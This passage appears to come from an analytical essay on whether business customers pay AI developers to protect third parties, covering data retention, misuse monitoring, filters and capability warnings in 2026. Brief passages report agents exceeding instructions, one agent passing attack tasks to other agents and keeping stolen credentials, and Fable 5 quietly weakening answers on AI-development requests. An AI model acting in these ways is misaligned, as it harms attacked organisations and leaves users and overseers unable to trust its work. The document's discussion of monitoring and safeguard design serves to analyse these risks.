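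Copyright shows how harm to third parties can become a standard subject of contracts. Training a model on pirated books harms authors, but business customers ask about it because they fear that a copyright owner could sue them over what the model produces. Large developers responded by offering business customers indemnities, or promises to cover the cost of such claims. Copyright claims can be expensive. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit by authors over its own use of pirated books.

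Customers have a legal reason to care about the authors whose work is in a supplier's training data. Once the supplier has promised to indemnify its customers, they have less reason to ask how it got that data, as with Grossman's warranty.

No supplier could offer a believable indemnity against a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could make customers delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Those customers would presumably be protecting their own AI supply and government business.

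In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to write contracts that protect the government's data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Separate guidance required agencies to test AI before using it in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to assess the likely effects on the public. That guidance addresses harm to third parties, but only from the agency's own use of the model. An agency that processes benefit claims could follow it fully without learning what a terrorist could do with the same model.

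Private purchasing has the same gap, because buyers investigate only the system they are about to install. None of these questionnaires, certificates and rules normally requires a supplier to show how much its model would help with a biological weapon. NIST, the American standards institute, published a voluntary risk profile for generative AI in 2024 that includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among its twelve risks, so a buyer who worked through it would come across the question. The profile has no separate entry for loss of control.

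### Free models with little safety information

Some businesses avoid most of these negotiations by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kahn noted that several Chinese companies had released powerful coding models for free, and that models from Anthropic's main rivals were considerably cheaper than Claude. Most businesses would still pay more for even slightly better accuracy, but Kahn expected that to change if the gap narrowed. IBM had built its AI strategy around open models but used Claude in a tool for programmers. Its chief commercial officer said a version of the tool built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive.

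Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. Alibaba had published much less about dangerous abilities than Anthropic or OpenAI. If Airbnb assumed that Qwen was dangerous because Alibaba had disclosed so little, that did not stop it from using the model.

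Businesses can test an open-weight model on their own work, so they don't need the developer to tell them how accurate it is. They can also run it on their own servers, which keeps their customers' data away from the developer. But this increases the risk to other people, because a developer that can't see how its model is used can't stop misuse, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. A purchasing department that cared only about data protection could still reasonably rate such a model the safest on its list.

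Widespread use of these models doesn't prove that businesses don't care about risks to strangers. A company that downloads a free model pays its developer nothing, so even a concerned manager might conclude that using it does no harm. The most capable models may also be the most dangerous, so a customer who chooses a weaker model with no safety report may not be choosing the greater risk.

### Who pays for accidents

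For ordinary accidents, business customers can create a real incentive for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer that supplies several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency suffers the bad publicity or the fine, and the developer suffers nothing directly. The model has four steps:

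1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the developer for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

At each step, everyone knows what has already happened and anticipates what will follow. An agency's cost per booking is

*a* + *b*/*N*^β,

where *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, *b* is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, and β describes how quickly extra data prevents them. The agency adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves:

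*N* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the price of an example, and *A* is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. Competition makes *A* larger than it would be if the industry acted as one company, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not.

If four agencies offer close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, the formulas imply that each aims for about 73 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. Adding competitors doesn't always help, because with more agencies each sells less and has less reason to invest. The agencies may still invest too little, because total profit leaves out much of the harm that accidents do to travellers.

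The developer benefits from safety only because travel agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Suppose each of the developer's safety examples costs $1 and each of an agency's costs $10. The developer's examples are less relevant to travel, so 100 of them improve safety only as much as 10 of an agency's, and 400 only as much as 20. But the developer's examples benefit all four agencies. By spending $400, the developer could save each agency $200 on its own examples, or $800 in total.

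If the developer has enough bargaining power to get half of these savings as a flat fee, it will stop at 100 examples. One more would cost it $1 and save the agencies about $2, of which the developer would receive $1. It therefore spends a quarter of what would be best for the group. In Tsoy's model, charging by usage instead of a flat fee weakens the developer's incentive further.

The travellers may not notice if the developer underinvests. If each agency wants the equivalent of 50 of its own examples, it will add 30 when the developer provides 400, or 40 when the developer provides 100. The chatbots are equally safe either way, but the total bill rises from $1,600 to $1,700. Underinvestment makes the chatbots less safe only when the developer could supply more safety than the agencies would buy for themselves.

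Tsoy explicitly excluded catastrophic risk, and the incentives in Tsoy's model would not apply to it. The value of *b* includes only costs that reach the agency. If an AI model's failures hurt only strangers, who never sue the agency or complain about it, *b* is zero and under the formula no one invests. The agencies also couldn't make up for a careless developer. A travel agency can teach its chatbot the rules on cancellations, but it can't stop another customer from using the same AI model to design a virus.

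The model also assumes that agencies know how much safety training the developer has done when they negotiate the fee. Real agencies would have to ask, so a developer with a low accident rate has a reason to publish that rate. The developer in the tax-tool example has the same incentive, but here the customer is a business.

### Care for strangers as a sign of quality

Even purely self-interested customers (α = 0) could reward a developer for protecting strangers if they took it as a sign that the developer also looks after its customers. They might reason that a company that spends heavily on preventing pandemics is probably careful about data protection too.

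Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a substitute for reputation*, found this kind of reasoning among eBay shoppers. Sellers could give between 10 and 100 percent of an item's price to charity through a programme that handled the payments. The researchers compared more than 160,000 listings from 5,015 sellers who had listed the same item several times, with the same title and starting price but different donations.

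For sellers with the least customer feedback, a 10 percent donation raised the chance of a sale by 12 percentage points and the price by 4 percent. For those with the most feedback, the effects were less than a quarter as large. Buyers seem to have used donations to judge sellers they had no other way to judge, since buyers who simply liked charity should have rewarded both groups about equally. They were right to use donations this way, because sellers who donated more often received fewer complaints.

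Elfenbein and colleagues explained this with a model in which sellers who enjoy giving also check their goods carefully, while some of the others are opportunists who don't. Suppose an item is worth $50 if it works, a fifth of the sellers who don't donate are opportunists, and 30 percent of the goods that opportunists sell are faulty. Buying from a donor then avoids an expected loss of

0.2 × 0.3 × $50 = $3,

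so a buyer will pay a donor $3 more. If the donation is $5, an opportunist who copied the donors would lose $2 on each sale. A seller who gets more than $2 worth of satisfaction from giving will donate. If the premium were more than $5, opportunists would donate too, and a donation would no longer tell buyers anything.

The signal therefore works only if it costs more than it earns. The eBay premiums met this condition because they were smaller than the donations to charity. Customers who treat safety work as a sign of quality can likewise cover part of its cost, which helps a developer that already wants to protect strangers but can't give one that cares only about profit a reason to do the same.

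Frontier developers also resemble eBay's experienced sellers more than its new ones. Businesses can test Claude or ChatGPT on their own work and ask other customers about them, so they have little need for indirect evidence. The signal should be more useful to a new developer with no record. It also depends on the same companies being careful about both risks to other people and risks to their customers. That was true of eBay sellers, but a developer has a limited number of safety engineers, and those who work on biological risks aren't available to reduce wrong answers.

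Buyers also need to know that the seller has paid the cost. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2018) examined eBay sellers who promised donations that nobody could verify. Their listings were less likely to sell, although those that did sell fetched higher prices. These sellers also had lower quality ratings.

### The promise to pause

AI developers also make promises that customers can't easily check. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the development or release of a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. If customers paid well for protection against catastrophe, the company with the strongest reputation for safety would have had a commercial reason to keep the commitment, so its removal suggests that they don't.

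Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason that concerns safety more than sales. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's announcement of the change (2026) added that tests for biological risk had given ambiguous results, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

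Anthropic cited competition more plainly when it spoke to reporters. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A week before the change, Fortune (2026) quoted Dario Amodei as saying that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that safety attracts customers on its own.

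Customers could care about strangers to a normal degree and still leave a developer that had paused, so the change doesn't show that their α is zero. In the pandemic example, where a subscription caused $80 of expected harm, a customer with an α of 0.2 would pay $16 a year to avoid it. That customer would stay with the paused developer only while its rivals' newer models were worth less than $16 a year more. For a business, a model that saves each programmer one extra hour a month is worth far more than that.

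The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an escape clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

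Customers don't seem to have minded much when Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise. Consumers rushed to Claude four days later because of the Pentagon dispute, and few of them can have known about the withdrawal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described Anthropic's growth as huge until it slowed in the third quarter. Growth has many causes, so some businesses may have left because of the withdrawal without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own.

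Daniela Amodei told her Stanford audience that safety and sales had begun to conflict because Anthropic sometimes needs longer to understand a model's risks than customers want to wait. Her example was a powerful model that customers were asking for but Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities. The new policy likewise says that some safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

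Anthropic promised more disclosure in the same document in which it dropped the pause. It now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report covering its public models and any internal ones it thinks pose significant extra risks. One reason may be that a report costs a large developer little, whereas a pause could lose it customers. But Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, as Williams and Freund noted, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. A business that wanted to rely on these reports could make wider outside review a condition of its contract.

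## When protecting other people costs the customer

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts to its strongest models, and the models' answers, for 30 days to catch serious misuse. It did this even for companies whose contracts had promised that it would keep nothing. Much of the benefit would go to strangers, such as the people and firms that criminals might attack with Claude's help, while the drawbacks would fall on the customers. Their reaction is the closest available test of whether businesses will accept a disadvantage to themselves to protect other people.

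### The 30-day rule

The affected companies had zero data retention, meaning their supplier promised to delete their prompts and the model's answers after processing each request. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic stopped applying this promise on 9 June to Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against hacking and biological misuse. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

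A business could keep zero retention by staying with a less capable Claude model. If it used the new models, the rule overrode any retention terms it had negotiated. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that they could not opt out.

Anthropic already checked each request as it arrived, but some attacks look harmless one request at a time. It cited state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that its systems can detect only by comparing many requests. OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. An honest security engineer could ask either question.

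Only a small group of approved Anthropic employees could open a stored conversation, and only if the automated systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. They couldn't copy or download it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they opened one. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

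In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

### Why customers objected

In *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, a consultant told Forlini (2026) that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" and that the industry had "totally rejected" the rule. He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic.

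Some of the objections were legal. Strict rules govern who may see law firms' privileged documents, banks' market-moving information and drug companies' safety reports. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses told the company that if they let a new supplier store their data, they might also have to notify all their own customers and rewrite those customers' contracts. European companies must also consider data protection law.

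Others feared for their trade secrets. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir both warned businesses in July that AI developers could absorb their know-how. Nadella complained that customers who pay for AI also have to reveal their knowledge to make it useful. Both run companies that sell their own AI products, so they had a commercial reason to encourage this fear. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train models on business customers' data without permission, but Forlini found security experts who thought the developers might learn from it in subtler ways.

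Customers also got conflicting accounts of where their data would go. Anthropic's help page said that data from customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud would stay in their Amazon environment. Amazon's launch announcement, as quoted in the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, said the data would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary".

Customers can raise these objections and still care about strangers. A hospital that refuses to let a supplier store its prompts may be protecting its patients, who are also third parties to the contract. Under the rule, hospitals and law firms had to accept a small risk to people they knew and had legal duties towards, in return for less risk to people they would never meet. Even a manager with a fairly high α could refuse that.

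### Monitoring without the developer's staff

On 19 August OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. The announcement did not name Anthropic but said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their supplier keep sensitive content. The Wall Street Journal saw the promise as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

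OpenAI accepted Anthropic's argument that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough. It therefore previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. At the time, OpenAI was only testing the system with early customers, including Microsoft and Databricks. It planned to begin rolling it out and publish the technical details in September.

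Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. The public beta opened in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers.

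| Scheme | Where conversations are stored | Who reviews alerts | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | Approved Anthropic employees | Flagged conversations |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's security team | No conversations |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides whether to take action | The type and severity of the alert |

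Customers had objected to outsiders reading their data, and under both new schemes their own staff read it instead. This may weaken the protection for third parties. A security team has a clear reason to act on an alert about a thief using the company's account, but it may be slower to act when a colleague is harming someone outside the company. OpenAI learns what type of activity set off the alert and can take action itself, whereas Anthropic, according to its announcement, leaves the follow-up to the customer's staff.

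#### The temporary exemption

Anthropic's new system wasn't ready on 1 September, so the company gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready. About three weeks earlier, it had called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* extended the exemption to the new Fable 5.2. The exemption applied to a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic could withdraw it at any time. Anthropic kept running the filters that check each request as it arrives.

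For nearly twelve weeks before the public beta, some customers used Anthropic's strongest generally available model without the monitoring that the company had introduced to protect the public. The added danger was probably small, since people are unlikely to plan an attack using a bank's internal software. Still, Anthropic chose not to keep the 30-day rule in force until its replacement was ready.

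### Evidence of lost sales

Nobody has published a count of customers who left because of the rule, but there are signs that it reduced use of the models. Nvidia, Palantir and other companies restricted their employees' use of advanced models, according to reporting by The Information relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which traced those concerns to Anthropic's June change. An unsigned web page, *Zero, with an asterisk*, reports that the day after Fable 5 came out, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, although Microsoft resells the model. Forlini described businesses considering open-weight models instead, even though these take more technical work and sometimes perform worse.

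Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second. Mowshowitz considered this poor by Anthropic's standards and named its data retention rule as one possible cause. The other possible causes were that people disliked several Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and perhaps that businesses use less AI in summer. The retention rule and the dislike of Opus overlap as explanations because the rule covered only the Mythos and Fable models, so a company that insisted on zero retention and wanted to stay with Anthropic had to make do with models such as Opus.

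Anthropic also told investors about Fable's retention issues, on page 49 of the prospectus it filed on 26 October (*Form S-1*, 2026), as Mowshowitz pointed out. That makes retention a business problem worth investors' attention, but it is poor evidence of how much Anthropic lost. Companies put almost anything that might hurt sales into a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over what they leave out.

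The rule might have cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars without a clear sign of it in the revenue figures. Each percentage point of growth in the third quarter was worth about $116 million, so a loss that large would have lowered growth by only a few points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

Anthropic could measure the effect of data retention on use from its own records. On 1 September, eligible customers regained zero retention on Fable 5, while the model stayed the same. Anthropic also released Fable 5.1 that day, but it was available to customers who had never had zero retention too. If use of the two models grew faster among the newly exempt customers than among those who had never been exempt, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much retention had reduced use.

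The exemption may be the best public evidence. Anthropic knew how many customers were refusing to use Fable, and it granted the exemption from data retention before it had finished building the replacement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from businesses. OpenAI's announcement thirteen days earlier presumably made waiting riskier, but it can't have prompted the whole redesign, because the banks had already spent months working on it with Anthropic.

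### What customers would accept

More than 100 customers helped design the new system, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest American companies by revenue) and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic reported that the businesses it worked with generally understood why it wanted to keep data. Eight members of a risk centre run by the largest American banks worked out what they would need, including who would hold the encryption keys and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", as the centre's president put it in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A customer that wanted no monitoring at all would have had no reason to do this work. The Stack noted that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can scan.

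On the other hand, this is Anthropic's account of its own customers, and Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish. Wells Fargo's endorsement is about keeping its logs in its own environment under its own keys. Other customers praise control over data, confidentiality, and access to the best models in parts of the business where the old rule had prevented their use. No endorsement mentions the other people an attack might hurt.

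Monitoring also protects customers. Thieves who steal a company's login can use its account for their own attacks, and the company may not notice without a system that looks for abnormal behaviour. Pogorelec reported that in September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Monitoring can also catch a customer's own agents when they exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Banks also benefit when other customers are monitored, because banks are obvious targets for attacks launched from those customers' accounts.

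A customer's decision therefore depends on three amounts. Let *r* be the reduction in expected harm to other people, *g* the customer's own gain from the safeguard, and *k* what the safeguard costs the customer in money, legal work and lost usefulness. The safeguard changes what the customer will pay by

α*r* + *g* − *k*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that for each bank employee who uses the model, monitoring prevents $40 of expected harm to strangers. It also saves the bank $5 through better protection against stolen logins, but costs it $30 in legal work and worry about its data. The bank will accept the monitoring only if its α is at least (30 − 5)/40, or about 0.63. If letting the bank hold the data cuts the cost to $10, an α of 0.125 is enough.

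| | Cost to the bank | α needed to accept | Change in what a bank with an α of 0.2 will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer holds the data | $30 | 0.63 | −$17 |
| The bank holds the data | $10 | 0.125 | +$3 |

A safeguard that costs $30 and prevents $45 of harm is worth having, but a bank with an α of 0.2 would pay $17 less for a model with it than for one without it. After the redesign, the same bank would pay slightly more. This matches the order of events in 2026, and it could have happened without any change in how much anyone cared about strangers. If customers' own teams are less diligent than Anthropic's reviewers and the monitoring prevents only $20 of harm to strangers, the α needed rises to 0.25.

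If the bank's own gain were $10 instead of $5, it would accept the redesigned system even with an α of zero. The adoption of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore can't show that businesses will pay to protect strangers, but it does show that developers can sometimes get them to adopt such protection by making it cheap and useful enough. That is probably easier than changing how much businesses care about strangers.

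The 2026 dispute is also a slightly unfair test of α, because the rule suddenly changed contracts that companies had already signed. A business may resent a broken promise more than the new terms themselves. OpenAI seems to have understood this, since it told customers that it would share changes early and give them time to plan.

### Filters that stop honest work

Data retention mostly troubled customers' lawyers and security teams, but a filter can interrupt the work itself. A vaccine researcher may ask some of the same questions about a virus as someone who wants to spread it, and a bank's security staff look for the same flaws in its software as a thief would. A filter strict enough to block people with harmful aims will sometimes block these customers too.

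Across all users, safeguards that protect other people rarely block ordinary requests. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that filters designed mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons had raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, which could raise prices for every customer. In January 2026 it reported that a newer version refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and needed only about 1 percent more computing.

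The filter's mistaken refusals aren't spread evenly. Suppose one request in 200 involves legitimate biology that resembles weapons work, and all the mistaken refusals fall on that group. If the filter mistakenly refuses 0.05 percent of all requests, it blocks one in ten of those requests. A virologist might cancel a subscription because of a filter that an accountant would never notice.

Developers can inconvenience customers less by offering a weaker model instead of refusing. In 2025, when Anthropic's filters interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic considered less dangerous. In February 2026, OpenAI began using an older model to answer some coding requests that looked like risky hacking work. A weaker answer is usually better than none, but customers who paid for the stronger model may get a worse result on the difficult problems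 they bought it for.

Developers can also make exceptions for people they have checked. Approved partners can use Mythos 5, which doesn't have the extra safeguards Anthropic put on Fable 5. This makes the safeguards less of a problem for a large security company that can get approval, but does little to help a small laboratory that can't.

Filters are probably easier to sustain commercially than the 30-day retention rule was. They seriously hinder a few kinds of specialist, such as biologists, but hardly affect anyone else, so a developer risks losing only a small part of its market. The retention rule upset banks, law firms and hospitals, which buy a great deal of AI and have more bargaining power than most biologists.

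### Safeguards that don't help sell the product

In the usual order of unraveling, the safest seller publishes first. That order reverses when a safeguard's drawbacks for buyers outweigh its value to them (α*r* + *g* < *k*). The developer with the weakest protection for the public then has a reason to advertise that fact, while disclosure would make the developer with the strongest protection less attractive to customers.

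OpenAI's August announcement fits this pattern. Companies cared about what happened to their own data, so OpenAI had an incentive to publicise that it kept none. This is an example of unraveling on a risk borne by users, and it put pressure on Anthropic to drop a measure meant to protect third parties. In the same announcement, however, OpenAI presented its own monitoring system and explained why customers needed it.

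Anthropic had little choice about disclosing its rule, because secretly keeping data would have broken its contracts. Developers have more freedom over whether to disclose how they use filters. They could tighten one, or pass a request to a weaker model, without telling the customer, who would see only a worse answer and might blame the model. A developer that publishes its refusal rates and explains when it substitutes another model makes the drawbacks of its safeguards easy to see, and a rival that publishes nothing may look more useful than it is.

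Secrecy also has a commercial drawback, because customers can't help improve a safeguard they don't know about. The 30-day rule was unpopular because companies knew exactly what it required. But because they knew, the banks could also identify the parts they couldn't accept, mainly who held the data and who could read it. Anthropic then changed those parts while keeping the monitoring.

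## Whether admitting danger wins or loses customers

In the worked example, a bad test result could only lower what customers would pay. AI models are different, because the skill that makes a model dangerous is often one that customers want. A model that can find flaws in software helps criminals break into other people's systems, but also helps companies repair their own. Anthropic made this point in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. Warning customers about such a model therefore also tells them that it is capable.

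When a developer publishes an alarming result, the price a customer will pay rises by the value of the extra capability the customer infers. It falls by the customer's concern for the people the model might harm (α times the extra harm) and by the cost of any restrictions the customer now expects on using the model. The net change can be positive or negative. The figures below are invented, and show annual amounts per subscription for two customers with an α of 0.2. Each learns that their subscription does $80 more expected harm than they had thought.

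| | A software company reads that the model is good at hacking | An accounting firm reads that the model could help make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability inferred | +$50 | +$4 |
| Concern for others | −$16 | −$16 |
| Expected restrictions | −$10 | −$3 |
| Change in price | +$24 | −$15 |

The software company cares about strangers exactly as much as the accounting firm does, but it will pay more after the warning because skill at hacking tends to come with skill at programming. The warning would deter it only if its α exceeded 0.5.

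If most customers resemble the software company, unraveling happens in reverse order. The developer with the most dangerous model publishes first because it has the most capability to show. Customers then suspect that a silent developer has a weak model, and a developer whose model is bad at hacking gains nothing by proving it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had no AI product on sale when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications." *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model and described what it could do. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs after training only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead.

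In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions. The first was 8 percent of the full size and the next about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. Selected research institutions could study the full model before its public release in November.

*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the GPT-2 versions it had published. Its research partners had confirmed that the model's writing could seem as credible as New York Times articles. But OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, so withholding it could not have kept the technology scarce for long.

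Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, partly because people had never been able to produce fake text so easily. Sales can't settle the argument, because OpenAI didn't sell GPT-2. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, but an investment that large presumably depended on more than one press announcement.

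### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic's warning seven years later was far more specific. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic described flaws that maintainers had already fixed, but withheld the details of many others.

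Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In the card, Anthropic said it wasn't releasing the model generally because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", a phrase that could also have been used to advertise it.

Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined Anthropic in using the model to look for flaws. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

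Other companies soon wanted to join. Within a week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reported that banks without access were asking whether JPMorgan had gained an unfair advantage. Indian payment companies also pressed Anthropic for early access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

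This is good evidence that a warning can create demand, but almost no evidence about α. The banks had a selfish reason to want the model. If attackers were about to get something similar, each bank needed to find the holes in its own systems first, so Anthropic's warning advertised both a threat and the best available defence against it. Trump administration officials were also encouraging banks to use the model. And a customer who repairs a flaw in widely used software protects strangers as well as itself, so a bank could have made the same request whether its α was high or zero.

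Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, told reporters that everyone was trying to get access to the model but that it was right to limit it for now. He may have been thinking of the public, or just as easily of what a thief with the same model could do to Deutsche Bank.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the April warning, and that two months later anyone could buy a version of Mythos with some guardrails added. That version, Fable 5, cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

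The timing partly supports Marcus. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic had said publicly in April that it eventually wanted to sell models of this kind with better safeguards, and testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Even so, a customer who read both June announcements could reasonably wonder how firmly Anthropic had meant the first.

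Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for nine weeks, which gave up revenue, perhaps a lot of it. Its defenders can fairly argue that a company interested only in sales would have sold the model. But a developer might also hold a model back because it expects the publicity to earn more than the delay loses, or because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone.

Withholding a model is weak evidence that it is powerful. Suppose a strong model would earn $500 million in nine weeks and a mediocre one $50 million. The developer of the mediocre model gives up only a tenth as much by withholding it, so it can more easily afford to pretend that its product is too dangerous to sell. Donations worked as a signal on eBay because they cost honest sellers less than they cost opportunists, whereas withholding a model costs the honest developer more.

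Outside tests are much harder to fake. For the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, British government researchers had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025.

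The networks in the institute's tests had no defenders watching them, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the researchers couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. But Anthropic had clearly not invented the danger. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon exceeded the institute's projections too.

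Serazio (2026) made a milder version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that a warning can be both sincere alarm and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it as advertising. A technology that could end civilisation sounds capable enough to manage office email. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, had insisted that his colleagues' fears were not a marketing stunt, but Serazio's argument is compatible with that. Outside testing doesn't weaken this version and, if anything, makes the advertisement more persuasive, because customers can believe it.

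### When a warning brings restrictions

The third part of the price change, expected restrictions, soon became visible too. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would quietly weaken its answers when it detected certain requests about building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that within hours researchers and developers were complaining that they could no longer tell whether they were getting the model's best work. The complaints were about a restriction rather than a danger, and Anthropic drew them by disclosing it.

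Three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the only technique it had seen found minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Access later resumed.

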